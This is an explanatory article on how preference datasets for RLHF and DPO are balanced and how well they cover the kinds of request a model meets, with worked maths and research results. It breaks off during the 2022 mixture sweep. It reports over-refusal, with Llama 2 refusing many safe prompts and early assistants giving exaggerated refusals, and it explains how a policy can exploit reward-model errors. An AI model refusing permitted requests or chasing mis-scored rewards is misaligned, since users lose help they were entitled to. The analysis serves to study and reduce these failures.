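# Balance and coverage in preference datasets across helpfulness, safety and other criteria

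## How preference pairs train a model

A preference dataset records judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the preferred (or chosen) response and the rejected one. AI developers use these datasets to shape language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT, after the models have learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The prompts may range over coding, cooking, medical advice and requests for help with a crime, and the judgements may reflect accuracy, safety, brevity or an unrecorded mixture of criteria. Balance and coverage concern how the pairs are spread across these kinds of request and criteria, and how an uneven spread affects the resulting model.

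The classic way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) splits it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Next, they collect preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives a response a score predicting whether people would prefer it. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

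### From a label to a reward model

Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" Response A gives the right command in two lines. Response B is longer and friendlier and covers three operating systems, but gets one of the commands wrong. A labeller picks A. The dataset now contains the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ ("win") and the rejected response $y_l$ ("lose"), but not the labeller's reason for the choice.

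Turning such records into scores takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. A popular one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, apply it to language models. With $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the scores of the two responses, it reads

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B})=\sigma(s_A-s_B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

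The left side is the probability that a labeller picks A over B. A score depends on the prompt as well as the response, so the formulas below write the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ as $r(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being picked, and if A's score is 2 higher, it has an 88% chance.

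Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. The Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $N$ is the number of pairs and $i$ counts through them. If the reward model scores A two points above B, the pair contributes a loss of about 0.13. A tie costs 0.69, and scoring B two points above A costs 2.13. The training program changes $\phi$ in small steps to bring the average down.

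### From the reward model to the policy

In this literature the language model under training is called the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, given its parameters $\theta$. The third step of RLHF maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

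The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses to prompts drawn from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd responses that the reward model was not trained on and scores very inaccurately.

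In RLHF, the policy writes a new answer to a prompt, such as a Python question, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads the new answer, so the policy learns whatever the reward model gets wrong about a type of request. The prompts at this stage can differ from those in the preference pairs, so the developer has to manage the mix of requests in both sets.

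Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above has the form $\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

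$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, both responses in a pair share their prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of scores. So it cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

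Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, if the policy has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied score gap is only 0.14, so the pair still has a strong effect on training.

### Larger groups weigh more

Both losses are averages over pairs, and every pair enters on the same terms. Split the dataset into groups, with $n_g$ pairs in group $g$ and an average loss of $\mathcal{L}_g$ within it, and the total is

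$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\mathcal{L}_g$$

With 9,000 coding pairs and 1,000 medical ones, coding makes up 90% of the objective. A parameter change that lowers the coding loss by 0.01 and raises the medical loss by 0.05 still reduces the overall loss, because 0.9 × 0.01 is more than 0.1 × 0.05. Coding gets more weight because it has more pairs, even if nobody decided that it matters more.

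A group's influence on training also depends on how well the model already ranks its pairs. Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO update weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implied scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Differentiating the Bradley-Terry loss gives the same factor. A pair has a weight of 0.12 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 0.88 if it scores 2 points lower. A small group that the model keeps ranking wrongly can therefore affect training more than its share of the data would suggest, and a large group of easy pairs can affect it less.

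A prompt can also gain weight less visibly, by having more ranked responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. To correct this, Lambert describes dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. This evens out the weight of individual prompts but doesn't correct for having more prompts of one type than another.

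### Criteria and rubrics

A labeller may choose response A over response B because A is correct, or because it is short. A criterion is a quality like these that people or models use to judge responses; some papers call it an attribute, an aspect or a rubric dimension. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) criticises datasets that record only the winner, because a model trained on them can learn incidental patterns in the data, such as a preference for long responses whether or not they help.

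Their own dataset, built at Nvidia, rates each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table shows invented ratings on these attributes for the Python example.

| Criterion | What it covers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | 3 | 2 |
| Correctness | All pertinent facts, no errors | 4 | 2 |
| Coherence | Consistent and clear expression | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | Depth of expertise needed to write it | 1 | 2 |
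| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 1 | 4 |

A single overall label reduces all this to "A is better". Separate labels record that A scores higher on correctness and B on complexity and verbosity, while coherence provides no pair to learn from. If a reward model is trained only on the overall label, this pair equally supports preferring correct responses and preferring short ones, so the model needs other pairs to distinguish the two.

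About 200 annotators in the United States rated up to four responses to each of 10,459 prompts, judging each response on its own, for a final total of 37,120 rated responses. The four specific attributes together accounted for 73% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness had by far the strongest correlation with helpfulness (0.85), while verbosity had a much weaker one (0.26). In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose to 0.94. Ratings that closely correlated are nearly interchangeable, so the number of criteria in a dataset can overstate how many different things a model learns from it.

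Using a criterion also requires deciding whether to aim for more or less of it. By default, Wang and colleagues asked their trained model for the top rating on all five attributes, including verbosity. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering several attributes at once, uses HelpSteer as one of its test beds and steers towards helpfulness and coherence but away from verbosity.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the human raters with GPT-4. They gathered 63,967 instructions, sampled four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They did not score safety, and they deliberately left out safety conversations. To train a reward model, they averaged the four scores into one. Averaging again loses information, because a response with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 ties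 with one that has four 4s, though most people would want to know about the 1.

Mild evidence suggests that scoring aspects separately helps even when the scores are averaged into one number. Cui and colleagues compared a reward model trained on averaged aspect scores with one trained on a single overall score from GPT-4, mixing the same other datasets into both. Across four sets of human preferences, the model trained on aspect scores predicted the preferred response 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on overall scores. Most of the gap came from OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons (65.2% against 62.0%). Some of the difference may be because GPT-4 saw all four responses side by side when it scored aspects, but one at a time when it gave overall scores.

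The written instructions behind such scores form a rubric, a list of criteria, often with weights, that a human or model judge applies to a response. UltraFeedback's rubric defines each score from 1 to 5 for each aspect. Other rubrics are looser. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt for model judges that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and includes an instruction to ignore length. The judge decides how to trade off the criteria. UltraFeedback's average gives each aspect a nominal weight of a quarter, but a criterion's actual influence on the result may differ from its nominal weight.

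According to Lambert, most developers then reduce ratings to chosen and rejected labels. For Llama 2, Meta kept some of the detail this discards by requiring a wider gap between the two responses' scores when labellers had a stronger preference. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

### The HH-RLHF dataset

Much of the research on balance uses HH-RLHF (the "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless"), a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built it for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to find out whether preference training could produce an assistant with both qualities. They mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

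They ran two separate collections. In the helpfulness collection, workers asked a model for assistance with any text-based task and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the red-teaming collection (red-teaming means attacking a system to expose its faults), workers tried to provoke harmful output and picked the *more harmful* response, so for training the other one counts as the better. The data came in over three stages:

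| Stage | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several sampled responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Helpfulness data makes up about 73% of the total. The first stage was nearly even, and almost all of the imbalance came from later stages, which also used better models. The two parts therefore differ in response quality as well as size.

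Each pair has one label, based on usefulness in the helpfulness collection and on harm in the red-teaming collection, so no pair is labelled for both. Workers recorded how strongly they preferred one response, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

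The dataset was still widely used. Rafailov and colleagues used it to test DPO, and Cui and colleagues trained and tested their reward model on its helpful part. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They counted more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it, and found that many of the chosen "harmless" responses were merely less bad than the rejected ones.

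### False refusal and XSTest

Safety pairs often consist of a harmful request, a refusal marked as chosen and a compliant answer marked as rejected. A model trained on these pairs can overgeneralize and refuse a request it should have answered, which is called a false refusal or over-refusal. The Python question might trigger one because it contains the word "kill". It is a borderline prompt, meaning a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

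*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) checks for this with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts include 25 for each of ten ways of resembling an unsafe prompt, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence inside video games and historical events. Most of the unsafe prompts are small edits of a safe one. For example, "Where can I buy a can of coke?" is safe, and its unsafe partner asks for a *gram* of coke. The test needs the unsafe prompts because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

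Röttger and colleagues sorted each response by hand into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, with two annotations per prompt. A partial refusal might lecture the user on violence and then give tips for killing time at an airport. Any direct attempt at an answer counts as compliance, so the test measures whether a model tries to answer, not how well it does. They also tried a script that looks for stock phrases at the start of a response. It ranked the models in the same order, but it counted a sympathetic reply about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply opened with "I'm sorry".

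The results are for models from 2023 and are of historical interest now, but they show why a test needs both safe and unsafe prompts. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe ones. An early Mistral model without safety instructions refused almost none of the safe prompts, but fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and 97.5% of the unsafe ones. The test uses only short English questions in single-turn conversations, so a bad result is more informative than a good one.

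Röttger and colleagues suspect the cause lies in the training data. If words like "killing" appeared in Llama 2's safety data almost only in dangerous requests, the model could have learned to react to the word instead of the request. They could not check this because Meta had not published the data.

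## Balance, coverage and representativeness defined

A grid shows how a preference dataset is spread. Each row is a prompt type, each column is a criterion, and each cell holds the pairs in which labellers judged responses to that type of prompt by that criterion. The coarsest useful grid for HH-RLHF has two rows and two columns:

| | Judged on helpfulness | Judged on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for assistance | 118,000 | 0 |
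| Attempts to provoke harm | 0 | 44,000 |

A summary that gives only the sizes, 73% and 27%, leaves out the two empty cells. Splitting the rows further, into coding, medicine and so on, would reveal more gaps but leave fewer pairs in each cell.

### Shares, counts and targets

Let $n_c$ be the number of pairs in cell $c$ and $N$ the total. The cell's share of the data is $p_c=n_c/N$. Let $q_c$ be its target share, meaning the weight that the cell ought to have given what the model is for. If $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the average loss in the cell, then

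$$\text{training minimises}\quad\sum_c p_c\,\mathcal{L}_c\qquad\text{while the aim is a low}\quad\sum_c q_c\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

The second sum covers requests the model has not seen, so its losses can be higher than the training losses even where $p$ and $q$ agree. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, use the same decomposition for machine learning in general. They call each group's share of the data its "allocation" and compare it with the group's prevalence in the population.

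*Balance* is how closely the distribution of pairs across cells matches a stated target. The ratio $p_c/q_c$ compares each cell's actual share with its target share. A ratio of 1 is on target, and 0.2 means the cell has a fifth of its target share. Equal shares are one possible target, but often an unsuitable one, since few developers want poetry to count for as much as medical advice. Calling a dataset balanced means little without stating $q$, which depends on the users and risks the developer has in mind.

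*Coverage* is whether each cell that matters holds enough informative pairs to learn from. It depends on the number of pairs in a cell, while balance depends on the cell's share of the dataset. A cell with 200 pairs out of 10,000 has the same 2% share as one with 20,000 out of a million, but the second gives a model far more to learn from.

*Representativeness* is how closely the dataset matches a named target, such as last month's usage of a product or the adult population of a country. This includes the contents of each cell, so a coding cell with the right share of the data can still be unrepresentative if all its prompts are about Python. A dataset can also be balanced against a target that isn't meant to represent usage, such as one that deliberately gives rare emergencies more weight than their frequency would.

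### An example with 10,000 pairs

Suppose a preference dataset contains ordinary, borderline and harmful prompts. For the ordinary and borderline prompts, the chosen response helps and the rejected one refuses. For the harmful prompts, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one helps. Every harmful or borderline prompt contains an alarming word such as "kill", and no ordinary prompt does.

Now consider a crude rule: refuse if the prompt contains an alarming word, and otherwise help.

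| Prompt type | Pairs | Share of data ($p$) | Target share ($q$) | Pairs the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 7,300 | 73% | 65% | 100% |
| Harmful requests | 2,500 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Borderline prompts | 200 | 2% | 10% | 0% |

The rule is right on 9,800 of the 10,000 pairs (98%), but only 90% of the time on the target. It refuses every borderline request, and a developer who looks only at overall accuracy on this dataset could easily miss that.

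The same gap appears in the loss. Suppose a reward model follows the crude rule and scores its favoured response 2 points above the other. Its loss is then 0.13 on each correct pair and 2.13 on each incorrect one. A model that also distinguishes harmful requests from borderline ones, with the same 2-point gap between responses, has a loss of 0.13 on every pair. Learning the distinction lowers the training loss by 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, but it would lower the loss on the target by 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. The improvement therefore has a fifth of the weight in training that it should have.

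The 200 borderline pairs are only 2% of the data, but they supply about 13% of the total pull on the model's parameters at this point because the model ranks them wrongly. A large model could well learn the exception. If one model can reach the lowest possible loss in every cell at once, the best solution is the same for any set of shares above zero. The shares matter when the model doesn't reach that loss in every cell because it is too small, training stops early or the labels conflict.

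If the 200 borderline pairs are removed, 74% of the remaining 9,800 are ordinary and 26% are harmful, almost the same as before. But the crude rule and the better one are now both right on every pair, with identical losses. These labels can't distinguish the two rules under any training method, and a million more ordinary and harmful pairs of the same sort wouldn't help. The rule the model learns depends on its earlier training and on which rule is easier to represent. Reweighting fails too, because there are no borderline pairs left to weight more heavily. Both rules would also score perfectly on a test set held back from the same data.

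With the 200 pairs, the dataset had a balance problem because it gave too little weight to cases the model could still learn from. Without them, it would have a coverage problem, which only new information could fix.

### Equal cells and faithful samples

A dataset can have the same number of pairs for every prompt type and still lack coverage. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs for each of ten prompt types, including borderline prompts. If both responses to every borderline prompt answer the question, and labellers choose the clearer one, the dataset has no comparisons between answering and refusing for those prompts.

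The Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Imagine that a reward model's score is $a$ points for answering the question plus $b$ times the clarity of the response. If both responses answer, the difference in their scores is

$$(a+b\,k_A)-(a+b\,k_B)=b\,(k_A-k_B)$$

where $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the clarity of the two responses. The value of answering has cancelled, so these pairs fit equally well whether $a$ is +5 or −5. For a pair to be informative about a criterion, its two responses must differ on that criterion, and the label has to depend on the difference. Near-duplicate prompts and careless labels can hollow out a cell in a similar way while leaving its size unchanged.

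A sample that is representative of usage can still have poor coverage. Suppose one request in 10,000 describes an overdose. A random sample of 10,000 requests will contain one on average, and 37% of such samples will contain none. The sample is representative, and balanced if the target is usage, but a model can't learn from it how to handle overdoses.

It may not even be the best sample for ordinary average performance. Rolf and colleagues model the loss in a group as

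$$\mathcal{L}_c\approx \frac{a_c}{n_c^{\,s}}+\frac{b_c}{N^{\,t}}+d_c$$

The first term falls only as the group's own data grows. The second falls as the whole dataset grows, since some of what the model learns from other groups carries over, and $d_c$ remains however much data is added. If the exponents $s$ and $t$ are the same for all groups, then for a fixed $N$, making each group's share of the data proportional to $(q_c a_c)^{1/(s+1)}$ gives the lowest average loss on the target. For the invented target of 65%, 25% and 10%, with the same $a_c$ for all three groups and $s = 0.5$, the best shares are 55%, 29% and 16%. The borderline prompts get more than their target share because an extra pair lowers the loss more in a small group than in a large one.

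The result is more useful for deciding which way to adjust a group's share of the data than for setting the exact share. Rolf and colleagues tested it on five datasets of images, book reviews and personal records, none of which contained preference pairs, and the fitted exponents often differed between groups. The experiments do support including a minimum share of each group. In an image task where animals made up 10% of the target and vehicles the rest, the overall loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. Between those levels the overall loss changed little, though the losses for individual groups could change considerably. A developer can therefore often improve results for a neglected group without making the average much worse, but won't notice the need by watching the average alone.

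### Prompts and responses

Coverage requires the right responses as well as the right prompts. A dataset might contain thousands of borderline prompts, each with two polite answers, but no examples of a rude answer being rejected. A reward model trained on it would have no direct basis for scoring rude answers if the language model later started to produce them.

Theorists of reinforcement learning usually mean this second kind when they write about coverage. They compare how often the trained policy $\pi$ gives a response with how often the model that produced the data, usually the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, gave it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the coefficient

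$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which averages the ratio over the policy's own responses. A value of 1 means that the policy behaves just like the model behind the data, and higher values mean worse coverage. Suppose the reference model answers the frozen Python question with a plain command 99.9% of the time and with a long script 0.1% of the time. If the trained policy writes scripts half the time, the ratio for scripts is 500 and the coefficient is about 250. The policy now depends heavily on judgements about scripts, and the data contains hardly any.

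Coverage is more complicated for preference data because each label compares two responses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) therefore defines its coverage coefficient over pairs of policies, one for each response in the comparison. To be well covered, a response has to appear in the data paired with another that makes the comparison useful.

### Rarely compared responses get wrong scores

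In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) use a three-armed bandit to show what thin coverage does to a reward model. A three-armed bandit is a standard toy problem in which a learner chooses among three options with unknown rewards. Here the options stand for three responses to a single prompt. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once.

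Under Bradley-Terry, option 1 should beat either rival 73% of the time. In a thousand comparisons with one rival, it wins about 731, and the score gap that best fits those results is $\log(731/269)$, almost exactly the true value of 1. Option 1 is compared with the other rival, option 3, only once, so its observed win rate on that pair must be either 0% or 100%. If option 3 wins, which happens with probability 0.27, the loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(r_3-r_1)$. This keeps shrinking as $r_3$ rises, and no other comparison limits $r_3$, so the best-fitting score for option 3 is infinitely far above option 1's.

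A policy trained to maximise this score, with the KL penalty relaxed, will always pick option 3 and get a true reward of 0. The thousand good comparisons don't prevent this, because none of them involves option 3.

This risk falls quickly with more comparisons. If the dataset compared options 1 and 3 nine times, option 3 would win the majority about 6.5% of the time, and with 25 comparisons less than 1%. But the risk also grows with the number of rarely compared responses. If ten inferior responses were each compared with option 1 once, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them won. Because training pushes the model toward the highest-scoring response, a single inferior response that wins by chance is enough to push it in the wrong direction.

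For a fixed mix of comparisons, a larger dataset does solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues cite the standard result that the estimated rewards approach the true ones as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. But they also prove that size alone does not guarantee a low loss. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a three-option problem in which the reward model's loss on new comparisons can be arbitrarily large with probability at least 0.09. In this construction, the rare comparison's share shrinks as the dataset grows, so its expected count stays at one. Something similar could happen to a developer who keeps adding easy coding pairs but no borderline ones.

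Real reward models are less fragile than this because they share parameters across responses and developers often train them for only one pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues show that stopping early helps in the toy problem. After one training step from equal scores, an option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the unlucky dataset, the scores of options 1, 2 and 3 are proportional to 461, −462 and 1, so option 1 still ranks first.

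The drawback of this protection is that a rarely compared response can't get a high score even if it deserves one, because it can't accumulate enough wins. Early stopping guards against large errors on rare cases by keeping the model's scores for them near neutral. Zhu and colleagues' own method, which gradually replaces the labels with the reward model's predictions, also learns the common comparisons and stays near neutral on the rare ones. A developer who needs the right answer on borderline prompts would still have to collect more of those prompts.

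### What offline and online training need

Training methods differ in how much response coverage they require. DPO is offline because it learns only from a fixed set of pairs, while standard RLHF counts as online because the policy also learns from its own new responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the two need different kinds of coverage.

The stronger kind is global coverage. It requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that

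$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

for every policy, every prompt that can occur and every response. In effect, the model that produced the data must have had a reasonable chance of giving any response at all. Local coverage asks for the same bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues show that DPO needs global coverage for a performance guarantee, as does a related offline method called identity preference optimisation, while local coverage is enough for online RLHF.

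The counterexample has three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and a reference model that never produces $y_3$. The ideal policy splits its probability between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Another policy's implied scores for those two responses are both too low by 0.01. With $\beta=0.1$, each probability shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the missing 9.5% goes to $y_3$. The DPO loss doesn't change, because both scores fell by the same amount, so this policy fits the data as well as the ideal one even though it sometimes gives a response the data doesn't cover.

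Online RLHF catches this because it calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. When the policy produces $y_3$, which the reference model never would, the penalty is unbounded. The guarantee also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, since an infinite score for $y_3$ could outweigh any penalty. Under these conditions, the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average squared error on the kind of responses in the data and $C$ is the coverage constant. DPO has a bound of the same form with the global constant, which is never smaller than the local one and can be much larger.

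This worst-case result shows that a policy can fit the data well and still fail, which is weaker than showing that DPO training produces such a policy. Language models also normally give every response a nonzero probability, so the ratio that is infinite in the proof is enormous but finite in practice.

Generalisation can also fill some gaps. In a simulation with 100 responses, Song and colleagues described each response by 16 numerical features and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and online training raised the probability of the best response, which was outside that group, because its features also occurred in responses the data covered. They then ran DPO on 500 responses with no shared features, using comparisons among half of them. This raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their quality. Likewise, an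 empty cell does less damage if the model can generalise correctly from neighbouring cells.

To test the theory on language models, Song and colleagues added a penalty to DPO that uses the model's own unlabelled responses to keep it close to the reference model. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, the penalty raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. These results fit the theory, but the method still did worse than full online RLHF, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the whole difference between DPO and online RLHF.

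Huang and colleagues attribute the problem more to DPO than to offline data as such. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. In the Python example, moving from 0.1% scripts to 50% gives a coverage coefficient of 250 but a KL divergence of 2.8. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.28 points of reward, so a reward model that overrates scripts by 0.6 points would make the move worthwhile. Their variant of DPO adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. It needs only single-policy coverage, meaning that the data must cover the good policy the developer hopes to match but can neglect bad ones. The proof relies on the Bradley-Terry model, and they show that no method can offer the same guarantee for preferences in general. The method also cannot recover a good kind of response that the data barely contains.

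### Coverage that improves during training

Those results take a dataset's coverage as fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study what happens when coverage changes. In on-policy DPO, the current model writes a batch of response pairs, a judge labels them, DPO updates the model, and the updated model writes the next batch. If the first update moves the model towards good responses, the second batch contains more of them, and its comparisons are more informative about the choices that remain.

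Their analysis compares how many preference pairs each method needs. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model covers the target policy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error that the developer will accept. In the worst case, a method that learns only from the starting model's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many. The number that on-policy DPO needs also grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, but $C$ does not multiply that term. The part that depends on $C$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, because each round shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor.

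The first batch still needs roughly $C$ pairs, a number that depends on the starting model's coverage. If that model almost never writes a good response, the judge has nothing good to choose and the model doesn't start improving. The theory also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a simplified class of policies and a judge whose labels follow the true preferences. If the judge is biased, the model converges on the judge's preferences instead.

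In an experiment on chat, Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a reward model as the judge. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, adjusted for length:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
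| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

On-policy training overtook the offline version in the second round. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, though, because on-policy training received newly labelled pairs in every round while offline training reused its old ones. Offline DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions (57.2 against 55.5).

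A more basic limit of on-policy training is that it doesn't add missing types of prompt. Each round brings new responses, but the prompts come from the same distribution as before. In the example with 9,800 pairs, the model could write and compare answers to ordinary and harmful requests indefinitely without meeting a borderline one. Kim and colleagues do describe a sampler that draws half of each batch from a distribution over both prompts and responses, calculated in advance so that the comparisons are informative in every direction the model can vary. In theory, two rounds are then enough, however poor the starting model's coverage is. But the calculation requires known features for every possible response to every prompt, and their experiments test simpler on-policy methods.

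## The proportion of safety data to helpfulness data

Preference data for an assistant usually mixes pairs that reward good answers with pairs that reward refusing harmful requests. Doubling the share of safety pairs doubles their weight in the loss, but affects some requests much more than others. The model will answer a request for a bread recipe at almost any proportion, but whether it answers a question about killing a frozen process may depend on the proportion.

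### How the share changes refusals

Take a group of prompts that look the same to a reward model, such as short questions containing the word "kill". In $n_h$ of the group's pairs the prompt is harmful and labellers chose the refusal. In the other $n_b$ pairs the prompt is harmless and they chose the answer. A model that can't tell the prompts apart has to give them all the same score gap, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

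$$r(\text{refusal})-r(\text{answer})=\log\frac{n_h}{n_b}$$

Putting that gap into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the odds of a refusal:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{refusal})}{\pi(\text{answer})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refusal})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{answer})}\left(\frac{n_h}{n_b}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model refuses half of these prompts, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the group has 40 harmless pairs. With 30 harmful pairs, the trained policy refuses about 5% of the time. With 60, it refuses about 98% of the time. Doubling the safety data reverses the model's behaviour on the whole group without changing any label.

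If the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, the best score gap has the right sign at any proportion of safety data. The proportion should therefore matter most for borderline prompts and for models that are bad at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. The formula describes an idealised model trained to the optimum, but most of the experiments below fit it reasonably well.

Refusal is also easy to learn. Bai and colleagues point out that a reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on nearly every red-teaming prompt, so the model only has to learn which requests are harmful. Many safety pairs can reward the same short reply, while helpfulness pairs reward many different answers, and what the model learns from one may be little use for the next. A safety pair can therefore change behaviour more than a helpfulness pair, even though both count equally in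 the loss.

Early in Bai and colleagues' project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. During training, one policy's harmlessness scores reached the top end of the range in the harmlessness data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness.

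More harmlessness data of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the model has little left to learn from further examples if a flat refusal already counts as the least harmful response. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it, but their labelling instructions had produced few examples of such replies. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage.

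### The 2022 mixture sweep

In the same paper, Bai and colleagues tested the effect of the proportion by training reward models on eleven mixtures, from 100% helpfulness data to 100% harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so the total stayed the same as the proportion changed. They repeated this with models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and tested each one on both kinds of data.

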